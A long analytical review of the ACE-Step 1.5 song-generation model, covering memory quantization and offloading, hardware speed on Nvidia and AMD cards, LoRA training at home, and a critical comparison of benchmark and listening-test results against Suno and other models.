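The program can store each weight in one byte instead of two, using INT8 quantization. It divides the weights into groups and gives each group a step size. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635. Dividing by 127, the largest number a signed byte can hold, gives a step of 0.005. A weight of 0.123 is then 24.6 steps, which the program rounds to 25 and later reads as 0.125. The error is never more than half a step, and the file shrinks by about half. In ACE-Step's *acestep.cpp*, the C++ version of the program, the turbo DiT takes 2.4 GB in an 8-bit format and the text encoder 0.75 GB. With the autoencoder, the total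 is about 3.5 GB, which leaves little room on a 4 GB card for intermediate results.

The program therefore also uses offloading, as the first ACE-Step did. It moves the text encoder from main memory to the graphics card to process the caption, moves it back, and then loads the DiT. A PCI Express 4.0 slot can carry about 32 GB a second, so moving the 8-bit DiT takes less than a tenth of a second at full speed. Even if the program did this at each of turbo's eight steps, it would add less than a second.

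With offloading alone, DiffSynth-Studio can run the DiT from 3 GB of VRAM with two-byte weights, because it copies in only the part it needs. But the other weights must then be kept in main memory. The standard download, with the 1.7-billion-parameter planner, contains almost 10 GB of weights, so a computer with only 8 GB of main memory would have difficulty running it this way.

Decoding can also exhaust the card's memory, because a four-minute song has 11.5 million time points. A layer that kept 128 two-byte numbers for every time point would produce 2.9 GB of output. The program therefore decodes the song in pieces and makes the pieces smaller when memory is short. If that fails, the computer's main processor decodes the song instead.

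The claim of less than 4 GB of memory is credible for the DiT, but it doesn't hold for the full design, which the abstract describes as having a language model "at its core". On cards with 6 GB or less, the program turns the language model off by default. Users can override this, but they may run out of memory.

### What each size of card can do

The program measures the card's memory at startup and chooses its settings accordingly. The table lists the defaults that ACE-Step's *GPU Compatibility Guide* gives for the 2-billion-parameter model. Where a cell has two values, the first applies with the planner on and the second with it off.

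| VRAM | Default planner | Longest song (minutes) | Songs at once | Networks that move to main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 GB | None | 6 | 1 | All |
| 4–6 GB | None | 10 | 1 | All |
| 6–8 GB | 0.6 billion | 8 / 10 | 2 / 2 | All |
| 8–12 GB | 0.6 billion | 8 / 10 | 2 / 4 | All |
| 12–16 GB | 1.7 billion | 8 / 10 | 4 / 4 | Text encoder and autoencoder |
| 16–20 GB | 1.7 billion | 8 / 10 | 4 / 8 | Text encoder and autoencoder |
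| 20–24 GB | 1.7 billion | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | None |
| 24 GB or more | 4 billion | 10 / 10 | 8 / 8 | None |

Below 20 GB, the program also uses 8-bit weights by default. In the table, a 20 GB card without the planner is limited to eight minutes while a 6 GB card can make ten, presumably because the larger card keeps everything in its own memory at full size.

For many home users, the important threshold is 12 GB of graphics memory, which is enough to run the 1.7-billion-parameter planner that Gong and colleagues used in their published comparison with other models. An 8 GB card runs the smallest planner, which the makers rate as weak at copying melodies. In the makers' program, the batches of eight songs that ComfyUI recommends fit on a 16 GB card without the planner and on a 20 GB card with it. Owners of smaller cards can make eight songs in several rounds.

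ACE-Step's early documentation recommended the 4-billion-parameter planner for machines with at least 16 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that planner takes 8 GB. The DiT, text encoder and autoencoder bring the total to about 14 GB, leaving under 2 GB for all intermediate results. The later guide offers this planner, the largest, from 20 GB and makes it the default only from 24 GB.

The team says it based the limits on tests with common hardware. Its test program can also imitate a small card by capping the memory on a large one. This is a good way to check whether a song fits in memory, but it gives little indication of speed, because a real 4 GB card is usually much slower. Older Nvidia cards, such as the GTX 1080, can't run the fast software that the team uses for the planner, so the program switches to a slower method.

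### Speed on Nvidia cards

Gong and colleagues report that ACE-Step 1.5 generates a song in less than 2 seconds on an A100 and less than 10 on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. ComfyUI's developers also report less than 10 seconds on the RTX 3090 for a four-minute song, which is more than 24 times playback speed. The first ACE-Step needed about 19 seconds for a song of that length on the same card, even at its faster setting.

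The RTX 3090 figure is plausible even with the planner on. The card can read about 940 GB of memory a second, so the standard planner needs at least 4.4 seconds to generate the audio codes for a four-minute song. That minimum would leave more than five seconds for the DiT and the decoder.

ComfyUI's developers also advertise that an RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card at the time, can generate a four-minute song in about one second. This figure cannot include the standard planner. The card reads about 1,800 GB a second from memory, so the planner would need at least 2.3 seconds to generate the audio codes alone.

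Skelton recommends a slower setting of 20 denoising steps instead of turbo's usual eight, which makes the DiT do two and a half times as much work. Even so, a recent Nvidia card generates a song in seconds, so it is practical to make eight songs and choose among them.

### What AMD users needed

Most AI software runs on Nvidia cards through CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computation on graphics processors. AMD's equivalent is ROCm. The ACE-Step code does most of its work through PyTorch, a library of neural network operations that comes in separate builds for CUDA and ROCm. With the ROCm build, the same model and weights can run on an AMD card.

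At launch, ACE-Step 1.5 was not yet a finished package for AMD users by the makers' own checklist, and the main difficulty was getting the right build. The early documentation warned that the standard start command could replace the ROCm version of PyTorch with the CUDA one. AMD users instead had to set up a Python environment by hand, install the ROCm build, add ACE-Step without the standard installer and start the program directly. The documentation told Windows users to follow the same steps with Python 3.11, but the makers later noted that AMD's official Windows builds work only with Python 3.12.

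ComfyUI Desktop, which installs like an ordinary Windows program, made this much easier. Version 0.7.0, released before ACE-Step 1.5, added official ROCm support, using ROCm 7.1.1. AMD presented ROCm 7.2 as a common release for Windows and Linux at the CES trade fair in January 2026, according to hardware reporter Zuhair's *AMD ROCm 7.2.2 Adds Support for Ryzen AI 400 CPUs*.

AMD's instructions for ACE-Step 1.5 have three steps:

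1. Update the graphics driver, which AMD distributes under the name Adrenalin Edition.
2. Install ComfyUI Desktop.
3. Among ComfyUI's audio templates, pick the one called "ACE Step 1.5 Turbo AIO".

"AIO" stands for "all-in-one", meaning that a single download replaces the separate files for each network. After the download, the program can generate songs offline.

### The graphics processor does the work

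AMD advertises the model for "Ryzen AI processors". These chips combine an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models using little power. The graphics processor almost certainly generates the music, although the name might lead readers to think the NPU does.

AMD's launch instructions for ACE-Step use ROCm and PyTorch, which AMD's later guide to ComfyUI on a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 says drive the chip's built-in Radeon 8060S graphics. A model usually needs a special version to run on the NPU. HotHardware's *AMD Unleashes Stable Diffusion NPU Model For Ryzen AI Laptops* reports that only two image models in the program Amuse could use the NPU, both in AMD's own number format. AMD mentions no such version of ACE-Step. Lemonade, a program for running AI models on AMD computers, uses the NPU for language models and speech recognition but the graphics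 processor for images, and its list of supported uses does not include music.

A buyer should therefore check the graphics processor, since two "Ryzen AI" laptops can differ greatly in graphics power. The Ryzen AI Max+ has an unusually powerful graphics processor that shares the computer's main memory. On AMD's 128 GB test machine, it could use about 94 GB, so every form of ACE-Step 1.5 would fit without 8-bit weights or offloading.

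### AMD's measurements

AMD says ACE-Step 1.5 generates music at roughly four times playback speed on the Radeon AI PRO R9700, a workstation graphics card, and about 1.8 times on the Ryzen AI Max+. TweakTown's *AI music generation comes to AMD Ryzen AI processors and Radeon GPUs* reports the underlying times, 30 and 66 seconds for a two-minute song. HighRoad Software, the maker of *SongForge*, a Mac program based on ACE-Step 1.5, measured 70 seconds for a track of 2 minutes 13 seconds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these times.

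| Hardware | Measured time | Times playback speed | Three-minute song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon AI PRO R9700 | 30 s for 2 min | 4.0 | 45 s |
| Ryzen AI Max+ | 66 s for 2 min | 1.8 | 99 s |
| A Mac running SongForge | 70 s for 2 min 13 s | 1.9 | 95 s |

The last column assumes that generation time is proportional to song length, which is only approximately true. All three machines generate a song in less time than it takes to play, but eight two-minute songs, generated one after another, take four minutes on the R9700 and almost nine on the Ryzen AI Max+.

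These speeds are surprisingly low compared with the makers' figure for the RTX 3090. The R9700 takes about six times as long per minute of music, although it is a much newer card with at least comparable computing power. The time spent reading the planner's parameters from memory explains little of the difference. A two-minute song needs 600 audio codes, and the standard planner's parameters must be read once for each code, which takes at least 3 seconds in total on the R9700 and 8 on the Ryzen AI Max+.

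AMD may have counted the time for loading the model, which the makers of ACE-Step probably left out. The planner may also have run inefficiently. On Nvidia cards, the makers' program uses a fast version of vLLM, software designed for language models, and ComfyUI may not have had an equivalent for AMD. A fair comparison would use the same song and settings in ComfyUI on both brands, and measure loading time separately. Until someone does this, AMD's figures are a reasonable guide to what its customers can expect, but don't show how good its chips are at this task.

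### Whether AMD optimized the model

TweakTown wrote that the model had "been optimized to run locally" on AMD chips. AMD did not make the model and does not claim to have done so, although TweakTown's summary called it "AMD's open-source ACE Step 1.5".

The word "optimized" is also misleading. AMD describes release-day support through existing software and mentions no changes to the model. It has optimized other models, however. The AMD announcement *Generative AI optimized on AMD Radeon graphics cards and Ryzen AI processors* describes a joint project with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Their engineers produced separate versions of image models, with "_amdgpu" in the name, that ran up to 4.3 times as fast on AMD hardware. For ACE-Step 1.5, AMD directs its customers to the ordinary ComfyUI template.

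However, AMD had improved the underlying software. Zuhair reports AMD's claim that ComfyUI ran five times as fast with ROCm 7 as with earlier versions. In its later guide, AMD also credits AOTriton, a set of fast routines for computing attention, with cutting the warm-up before the first image to seconds. ACE-Step 1.5 relies heavily on attention and may benefit from them too. These improvements apply to many models, and AMD gives no figure for how much they speed up music generation.

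ACE-Step's developers and users later added support specific to the model. The developers added start scripts for ROCm on Windows, which spare users most of the manual installation. ACE-Step's *acestep.cpp* can also run on AMD cards without PyTorch, through ROCm or Vulkan. Vulkan is an interface to graphics cards from different manufacturers, so it may help owners of AMD cards that ROCm supports poorly.

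One early user, the developer behind Sleeping Robots' *LoopMaker Web*, tried ACE-Step 1.5 on Linux with a chip from the Ryzen AI Max family and ROCm 7.0. The program crashed while loading the model on the graphics processor, so he ran it on the main processor, which was slower but stable. AMD promised support with ROCm 7.2, so the crash doesn't contradict its claim, but it shows how much depended on the ROCm version.

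ComfyUI Desktop also had problems. Under the announcement of its ROCm support, one user wrote that every workflow crashed and that he was going back to ROCm 6.4. In the forum discussion *Windows Desktop v0.8.28 won't start on AMD GPU*, a user reported that the program failed to start on a Radeon RX 6900 XT, a high-end card from 2020. Someone replied that the cause was a CUDA-only build of PyTorch and recommended community versions of ComfyUI. That conflicts with the official statement that the installer should select ROCm automatically, unless it treats older cards differently. Owners of recent, officially supported AMD hardware could install ACE-Step 1.5 easily, but others could still have to experiment. None of these users timed a song, so AMD's own measurements remain the main evidence of speed.

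### Training a LoRA at home

A home user can also adapt the model to a particular style with a LoRA add-on. Gong and colleagues advertise "one-click annotation & training" on eight songs in one hour with an RTX 3090. They list 12 GB of VRAM, which must be the amount the training uses, because the card has 24 GB.

ACE-Step's tutorial describes a process that takes more than one click. For each song, the user supplies the recording, its lyrics and a description with tempo and key. The planner can generate the description, but the user should check it. ACE-Step recommends a separate website for tempo and key because the planner tends to output made-up values, although ACE-Step's feature list includes extracting both from a recording. According to the tutorial, users must also correct automatic lyric transcripts by hand.

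The program then converts everything once into the form the DiT needs. The autoencoder turns the recordings into latents, and the encoders process the text. These networks don't have to stay in memory during training, but the user may have to restart the program between stages to free the memory they used.

Memory is again the main limit, and the makers give conflicting figures for it. They advertise 12 GB, but their tutorial lists a minimum of 16 GB, a recommended 20 GB, and typical use of around 17 GB for full-length songs. Shorter songs or different settings may explain the lower figure.

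Training needs more memory than generating because the program has to keep each layer's intermediate results to work out how to adjust the add-on. For a four-minute song, a single array of 3,000 positions with 2,048 numbers each takes about 12 MB, and each of the 24 layers produces many such arrays. Gradient checkpointing keeps only a few of these arrays and recomputes the rest when needed. Keeping one per layer would take about 300 MB. Checkpointing is off by default in the makers' trainer but on in the training toolkit Side-Step. *ACE-Step 1.5 LoRA Training Tutorial*, an anonymous community guide, lists Side-Step settings for cards with 8 to 10 GB and describes the makers' trainer as unstable and slow.

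The makers' claim of one hour to train on eight songs with an RTX 3090 is hard to judge without the number of epochs, or passes through the songs. The tutorial suggests 800 epochs for 10 to 20 songs. With eight songs, that would mean 6,400 song passes, or one every 0.56 seconds to finish in an hour. Skelton needed about two and a half hours for 23 songs with the default settings on an H200, a data-centre card several times as fast as an RTX 3090. That is 6.5 minutes per song, only slightly less than the makers' 7.5 on the much slower card. The makers therefore probably used far fewer passes or shorter recordings, and a home user who repeats Skelton's training should expect to wait much longer than an hour.

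The makers now recommend an alternative called LoKr, which they say cuts an hour of training to five minutes. LoRA builds its correction by multiplying two thin tables. LoKr uses the Kronecker product, which puts a scaled copy of one table in place of each number in another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\otimes B=\begin{pmatrix}B & 2B\\ 0 & B\end{pmatrix}$$

A 32 × 32 table of numbers and a 64 × 64 table can produce a correction for a 2,048 × 2,048 layer. Together they contain 5,120 numbers, compared with 65,536 for a rank-16 LoRA on the same layer.

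Every training pass still has to run the whole DiT, so a smaller add-on does not by itself make training twelve times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from fewer passes. LoKr's default learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 300 times LoRA's, so LoKr may learn in fewer passes. But the makers' default is 500 epochs for LoKr and 10 for LoRA, and they publish no comparison of the resulting songs. The five-minute figure is best read as the time for a quick first attempt.

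Skelton was pleased with the LoRA he trained in his own test. He reports that it imitated the style, voice and tone of the artist whose songs he trained it on, and that he could make new songs with it. He had corrected the descriptions and advises adding all the lyrics by hand, so his result reflects careful preparation as well as the training method.

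## How good the songs are

Gong and colleagues say in their abstract that ACE-Step 1.5 surpasses most commercial music models on commonly used measures. They base this on a comparison of 11 models in which computer programs did all the scoring. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompts and lyrics, which were in Chinese and English and covered 20 musical styles. ACE-Step 1.5 ran in its turbo form with the 1.7-billion-parameter planner.

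### What the programs measure

AudioBox Aesthetics, a program from Meta, predicts how people would rate a recording from 1 to 10 on production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), a report on a competition to predict the same ratings, explains what each one covers. Production quality is about the recording itself, and production complexity is about how much is going on in it. Content enjoyment is about the listening experience, and content usefulness is about how well the sound would serve as material for someone making, say, a video. The program is based on ratings from a pool of 158 trained annotators.

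Gong and colleagues treat a higher complexity score as better, but the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* points out that a higher score means only that the sound has more components. A piano solo should score low even if it is good.

SongEval deals with whole songs. Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SongEval*, collected 2,399 songs, nearly all of them AI-generated, and had musically trained people rate them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each song. A program then learned to predict their ratings, which cover:

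- **Coherence**: whether the sections fit together in music and mood.
- **Musicality**: how enjoyable the song is overall.
- **Memorability**: whether it has a tune, rhythm or line that sticks after one hearing.
- **Clarity**: how easily a listener can tell verse from chorus.
- **Naturalness**: whether the singer breathes and phrases like a person.

Style alignment and lyric alignment measure how well a song matches the requested description and lyrics. Gong and colleagues scored both with their own reward models, so other groups' results are not on the same scale.

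| Measure | ACE-Step 1.5 | ACE-Step 1.0 | HeartMuLa | MiniMax 2.0 | Suno v4.5 | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content enjoyment | 7.42 | 7.22 | 7.66 | **7.71** | 7.63 | 7.69 |
| Content usefulness | **8.09** | 7.52 | 7.89 | 7.95 | 7.85 | 7.87 |
| Production complexity | 6.47 | 6.50 | 6.15 | 6.42 | 6.22 | **6.51** |
| Production quality | 8.35 | 7.76 | 8.25 | **8.38** | 8.25 | 8.29 |
| Coherence | **4.72** | 3.99 | 4.68 | 4.61 | 4.64 | **4.72** |
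| Musicality | **4.67** | 3.73 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.62 |
| Memorability | **4.72** | 3.85 | 4.69 | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.71 |
| Clarity | **4.66** | 3.78 | 4.55 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 4.63 |
| Naturalness | **4.59** | 3.68 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.49 | 4.56 |
| Style alignment | 39.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 40.5 | **46.8** |
| Lyric alignment | 26.3 | 0.9 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.7 | **34.2** |

HeartMuLa is an open model from January 2026, and MiniMax 2.0 is a commercial one. The other five models in the comparison were Udio v1.5, Mureka V7.6, YuE, LeVo and DiffRhythm 2.

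### A lead of a few hundredths

ACE-Step 1.5 is clearly better than the first ACE-Step. It scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on every SongEval measure, and the singing, which barely matched the lyrics before, now follows them well enough to be usable.

ACE-Step 1.5 ties Suno v5 on coherence and leads it by only 0.01 to 0.05 on the other SongEval scores. One of the prediction programs that Yao and colleagues tested had the design that *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) later used as its official baseline. When they compared generators as a whole, its average squared error for musicality was 0.072, so it was typically off by about 0.27 points, five times ACE-Step's largest lead. Some of that error will be the same for both models and cancel out. The program is good at telling a strong generator from a weak one, but it can't reliably rank two whose scores differ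 by hundredths of a point.

The challenge's organisers also say that SongEval was trained on songs from Suno, Udio, Mureka, DiffRhythm and YuE. They count ACE-Step among the generators not in its training data. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another song model, doubts that a judge trained on about 2,000 songs works reliably on new material.

Gong and colleagues do not say how many songs they scored or whether they chose the best of several attempts. In their discussion, they mention usefulness and production quality but leave out enjoyment, where ACE-Step 1.5 came eighth of the 11 models and below all five commercial ones. They also cite memorability and naturalness as proof of "superior temporal consistency", which neither measures.

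On style, ACE-Step 1.5 was the best open model but trailed Suno v5, MiniMax 2.0 and Suno v4.5. On lyrics, it trailed those three and HeartMuLa. These results are more convincing than the rest of the table because any bias in the judges should have helped ACE-Step. The team had used similar reward models to select the training data, so ACE-Step 1.5 was trained on songs that such judges rate highly. Bias usually favors a developer's own model. For example, the WanSong project built its own musicality judge, which gave WanSong's model 5.49 and Suno v5.5 4.31, although SongBench, an outside judge, put the two within 0.3 points of each other on every score.

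### The makers' listening test

Listeners also heard pairs of songs made from the same prompt and lyrics, without knowing which model had made which, and picked the better one. Gong and colleagues report that ACE-Step 1.5 ranked between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5.

They combined the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every song generator a strength $p$ such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

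A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, its strength comes out 1.5 times as high. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale known from chess, where only the difference between two ratings $R$ matters:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

In September 2026, Suno v5 scored 1137 and v4.5 scored 1065 on the *Instrumental Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The 72-point difference means that v5 wins about 60% of comparisons with v4.5, since $1/(1+10^{-0.18}) = 0.60$. A model exactly halfway between them would beat v4.5 55% of the time and lose to v5 55% of the time.

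Placing a model in such a narrow gap takes many votes. One needs about 400 votes on one pair of models to tell 55% from an even split. With 50 votes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Gong and colleagues do not give the number of listeners or pairs, and they publish no scores or confidence intervals, so the result could be based on thousands of votes or a few dozen.

Staff at StepFun, which co-leads the project, organised and ran the test, as they had for the first version. Blind voting prevents listeners from favouring a brand, but the organisers still choose the prompts, the listeners and the songs. The test followed the protocol of *Music Arena* (2025), a public website where people compare music models. Music Arena's developers regularly release the votes so that others can check the rankings, but the ACE-Step paper was published without its votes.

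Listeners ranked the model against Suno but didn't compare turbo with the slower SFT form, so the test can't support Gong and colleagues' further conclusion that fast generation doesn't reduce quality.

### Missing from the leaderboards

ACE-Step 1.5 is not on either of Artificial Analysis' independent music leaderboards, where a ranking would settle much of this. The instrumental leaderboard had 16 models in September 2026. The one for songs with singing, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, had 13 in early November, led by Suno v6 with a score of 1144.

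The rules make these boards more trustworthy than most tests run by model makers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes from its own vetted listeners count, and they must hear at least ten seconds of each track. The company sets all tracks to the same loudness beforehand, because people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings. Each model makes one track per prompt, so nobody can pick the best of several attempts. Most models on the vocal board have more than 3,000 comparisons, but their ratings are still uncertain by 18 points in either direction.

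ACE-Step's absence from the Artificial Analysis leaderboards is weak evidence about its quality, because Artificial Analysis mostly tests models that companies offer as an online service, and ACE-Step 1.5 is mainly a download. To be on the vocal leaderboard, a model must also write its own lyrics, which ACE-Step's planner can do.

The board does include MiniMax Music 3.0, whose weights are public. It ranks ninth, and its rating is fixed at 1000 as the reference point. In other tests, described below, ACE-Step 1.5 did as well as this model or somewhat worse, so a reasonable guess for its rating is a little under 1000. At that rating, by the formula above, a listener would prefer Suno v6 to ACE-Step 1.5 in at least 70% of comparisons.

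### What rivals' listeners thought

The most informative listening test comes from *LeVo 2* (2026), a paper that presents a competing open song model of the same name. In May 2026, 20 music professionals who had not worked on that model rated full-length songs from 1 to 10. Each system made 100 songs in Chinese and 100 in English from the same inputs, and the 95% confidence intervals are within 0.05 points.

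| Rating | ACE-Step 1.5 | HeartMuLa | LeVo 2 | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall musicality | 4.76 | 4.07 | 5.48 | 5.72 |
| Melody | 5.71 | 4.94 | 6.12 | 6.38 |
| Arrangement | 5.82 | 5.05 | 6.42 | 6.55 |
| Structure | 5.70 | 4.92 | 6.11 | 6.17 |
| Sound of the voice | 5.62 | 4.98 | 6.53 | 6.77 |
| Sound of the accompaniment | 6.10 | 5.80 | 7.10 | 7.10 |

ACE-Step 1.5 was clearly the best of the five older open models, but it scored almost a full point below Suno v5 overall. The gap was smallest for structure (0.47), which fits a design that plans the song before rendering it, and largest for the sound of the voice (1.15).

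These results are hard to reconcile with the makers' test. The professionals did not rate Suno v4.5, but they gave MiniMax Music 2.5+ an overall score of 5.22. On the instrumental leaderboard, Suno v4.5 is 30 points above MiniMax Music 2.5+. If the same holds for songs with singing, the professionals would have rated Suno v4.5 above ACE-Step 1.5 too.

LeVo 2's developers had an interest in their own model's success, and it ranked first among the open models. They had less reason to favour HeartMuLa or YuE over ACE-Step, so their ranking of the other open models is more trustworthy. In their tests, Gemini judged that ACE-Step matched the requested genre better than any other open model, scoring 7.21 out of 10 against 6.15 for LeVo 2, and produced the requested instruments 89% of the time. *LeVo 2* attributes this to ACE-Step's carefully labelled training data. An earlier Gemini model wrote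 many of those labels, so a Gemini judge may classify genres in a similar way, which could inflate ACE-Step's score.

*MusicSTAR* (November 2026), a paper on another song model, reports listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. The new model averaged 4.01, LeVo 2 3.72, ACE-Step 1.5 3.66, MiniMax Music 3 3.60 and HeartMuLa 3.57. ACE-Step 1.5 was the best of the existing models at following instructions and at blending voice and accompaniment, but second-worst on lyrics. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the small gaps are hard to interpret. Still, nine months after its release, ACE-Step 1.5 scored about as well as open models released months later. Its AudioBox score for enjoyment was 7.68 in this paper, as high as LeVo 2's, so its poor result in its makers' own table may have had more to do with the choice of songs than with the model.

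Each paper either ranks open models below the best commercial ones or doesn't compare the two. *CMI-RewardBench* (March 2026), a study of programs that judge music, also found that closed models took most of the top five places on every measure.

### WildSongBench

The widest automatic comparison is WildSongBench, which *YuE2* (2026) introduced in September along with the successor to YuE. It has 192 requests like those real users write, 94 in Chinese and 98 in English. The paper covers 17 settings: 15 existing models and two ways of running YuE2. Except for one YuE2 setting that chose from eight songs, each setting made two songs per request, and the one with fewer errors in the lyrics counted.

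The team that ran this test had close ties to ACE Studio and StepFun, the companies behind ACE-Step. The paper's lead author has an ACE Studio address, and its contributors include Joe Guo, ACE Studio's chief executive, and two people from StepFun. The team had good reason to favor YuE2 but little to gain from making ACE-Step 1.5 look bad. It was also unlikely to run ACE-Step 1.5 incorrectly, because it included colleagues of the model's developers.

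In this table, the ranks are among the eight public models that already existed, including ACE-Step 1.5 itself.

| Measure | ACE-Step 1.5 | Rank | Suno v4.5 | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SongBench average (1–10) | 6.01 | 5 | 6.70 | 6.87 |
| SongEval average (1–5) | 3.85 | 4 | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| AudioBox production quality (1–10) | 8.05 | 5 | 8.25 | 8.17 |
| Match with the request (0–5) | 4.58 | 1 | 4.41 | 4.59 |
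| Match with a style description | 0.44 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Phoneme errors in the lyrics | 7.5% | 2 | 5.8% | 8.1% |

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) released *SongBench* in April. It is a newer judge than SongEval and gives each song seven scores, for qualities such as melody, arrangement and mixing. Seven of its eight authors also worked on LeVo 2, which has the best SongBench average of the eight models here.

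These results are nearly the reverse of those in the makers' table, where ACE-Step 1.5 led on musical quality and trailed on following the request. On WildSongBench it follows requests about as well as Suno v5 by one measure, though not by the other, and it is well behind on musical quality. The difference is easiest to see in SongEval, because both teams used it. The figures below are averages of the five SongEval scores.

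| Model | Makers' test | WildSongBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 4.67 | 3.85 | −0.8 |
| Suno v5 | 4.65 | 4.36 | −0.3 |
| HeartMuLa | 4.58 | 4.55 | 0.0 |
| Suno v4.5 | 4.56 | 4.37 | −0.2 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.85 | 3.52 | −0.3 |
| YuE | 2.85 | 3.22 | +0.4 |

Most models scored slightly lower when the prompts changed. ACE-Step 1.5's score fell far more than any other model's, taking it from slightly ahead of Suno v5 to half a point behind.

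The prompts are the most likely reason ACE-Step 1.5 did better in its makers' test than in WildSongBench. Gemini wrote the structured prompts for the makers' test, and its labels were the starting point for the captions ACE-Step 1.5 learned from, so those prompts probably resemble the training data. Gong and colleagues may also have picked the best of several songs or used better settings. *YuE2* lists ACE-Step 1.5 at more than 3.58 billion parameters, while the turbo DiT and its text encoder have only about 3 billion, so a missing planner doesn't explain the gap. Home users write less tidily, and their prompts are more like those in WildSongBench, so its scores are the better guide to what they can expect.

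HeartMuLa's score is steady for a different reason. *YuE2* notes that HeartMuLa's developers used SongEval to choose training examples and to build the preference pairs for its final training. HeartMuLa therefore gets the highest SongEval score of all 17 settings, above every version of Suno, but the professionals in the LeVo 2 test placed it well below ACE-Step 1.5. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) says that "automatic evaluators can be gamed". SongBench has limits too. It scores YuE2's best-of-eight songs above those of Suno v6, but when experts compared the two, 59% of their judgements favoured Suno v6 and 32% favoured YuE2. These experts did not hear songs from ACE-Step 1.5.

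### Two very different error rates for lyrics

WildSongBench reports a phoneme error rate of 7.5% for ACE-Step 1.5, the second lowest among the older public models after MiniMax Music 3. *LeVo 2* reports 19.35%, which is nearly as high as YuE's rate and too far above 7.5% to be explained by chance.

*YuE2* used a speech recogniser to transcribe each song by a public model four times and counted only the transcript with the fewest errors. It then reported the better of the two songs. Both choices lower the error rate, and the second helps ACE-Step 1.5 more than it would a more consistent model, because ACE-Step's results vary from one attempt to the next. Suno v5 did not get the benefit of four transcripts, so ACE-Step's lower error rate, 7.5% against 8.1%, does not show that it is better than Suno.

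Other models' error rates vary just as much between tests. LeVo 2's is 8.55% in its developers' test and 26% on WildSongBench. Suno v5's is 12.4% in *LeVo 2*, 8.1% in *YuE2* and 22.8% in the WanSong report. Error rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even the ranking of models within one paper can depend on the recogniser and the lyrics.

The two figures for ACE-Step 1.5 probably describe two ways of using it. A user can expect a fair number of wrong or missing sounds in a single song, but far fewer after making several and keeping the clearest. Lyrics are also one of its weaker points according to the makers' own lyric score and the *MusicSTAR* ratings.

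### Faults that users run into

Users have reported skipped words and uneven results, which is consistent with these findings. Few careful reviews have been published, and most hands-on accounts describe a handful of songs.

*Song models*, a page of test results on Hugging Face, is more systematic. It compares eight configurations in ten genres, with three random starting points each, but later tests showed that one setting had spoiled the whole benchmark. ACE-Step's code switches on a correction called `dcw_enabled` by default, which adjusts the latent at every denoising step. With it on, a speech recogniser transcribed a 30-second clip from the XL version's SFT form as the single word "so". With it off, the same prompt and random noise produced a clip that the recogniser transcribed as the actual lyrics. Changing the guidance, the number of steps, the planner and several other settings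 one at a time made no difference.

This concerns the larger model of April 2026, and other versions may not respond the same way. But it shows that an outside tester who keeps the defaults can measure a bad setting instead of the model. A similar fault might have contributed to the high error rate in *LeVo 2*. It can't explain the low musical scores on WildSongBench, where the lyrics were easy to understand.

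ACE-Step 1.5's speed makes up for part of its inconsistency. *Ghost in the Encoder* uses the model because it is much faster than open models of comparable quality. None of the comparisons above accounts for speed. If a test gave each model equal time instead of an equal number of songs, ACE-Step 1.5 could make dozens of attempts while a slower model made one.

It is unclear how much choosing from more attempts would help. Choosing from eight songs instead of two raised YuE2's SongBench average by 0.23, from 6.73 to 6.96, while ACE-Step 1.5 is 0.86 behind Suno v5 on that measure. YuE2's gain also overstates the benefit, because its developers chose the songs partly by their SongBench scores. More attempts can produce a version without skipped words, but they are unlikely to improve the sound of the voice, which is much the same in every attempt.

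### The 17-point checklist

Gong and colleagues argue that scores for sound quality miss what matters to working musicians, and they propose their usability checklist as "a new evaluation paradigm". Its 17 points cover access, speed, robustness, editing, creative use and musical knowledge. They did not score ACE-Step 1.5 or any other system on it.

The underlying complaint is fair, because neither AudioBox nor SongEval tests repainting, covers or track extraction, and a higher memorability score doesn't help a producer who needs to replace one line of a chorus. But the checklist has two problems as a measure.

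Many points follow ACE-Step's own feature list. A system should handle more than 50 languages, produce pieces of up to ten minutes, and run on a graphics card with less than 8 GB of memory. The makers advertise the first two figures for ACE-Step 1.5 and say it needs less than 4 GB. Suno fails the requirement to run on home hardware by definition, regardless of the quality of its songs.

Other points have no pass mark. The "Serendipity Coefficient" requires many varied candidates that lead to happy accidents, but it has no formula. "Inspiration Unblocking" is about whether the system helps with writer's block, and two testers could easily disagree about either point.

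ACE-Step 1.5 would not fully meet even the requirements that are easy to check. The turbo version can't produce the separate tracks that the list requires, and results still depend partly on luck. There is evidence of quality for about ten of the 50 languages.

Some points on the list would make good tests with a little work. One is that a model should understand terms such as "Phrygian mode", a scale with a lowered second note. A tester could request 100 melodies in that mode and have a musician count how many use it. For repainting, listeners could try to find the edited passage in a song. If they did no better than chance, "seamless" would be a fair description.

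## Where the training music came from, and what users may do with the songs

ACE-Step 1.5's developers advertise it as "Commercial-Ready". How safely users can sell its songs depends partly on the music it was trained on, and public statements about that music conflict.

### Conflicting statements about the training music

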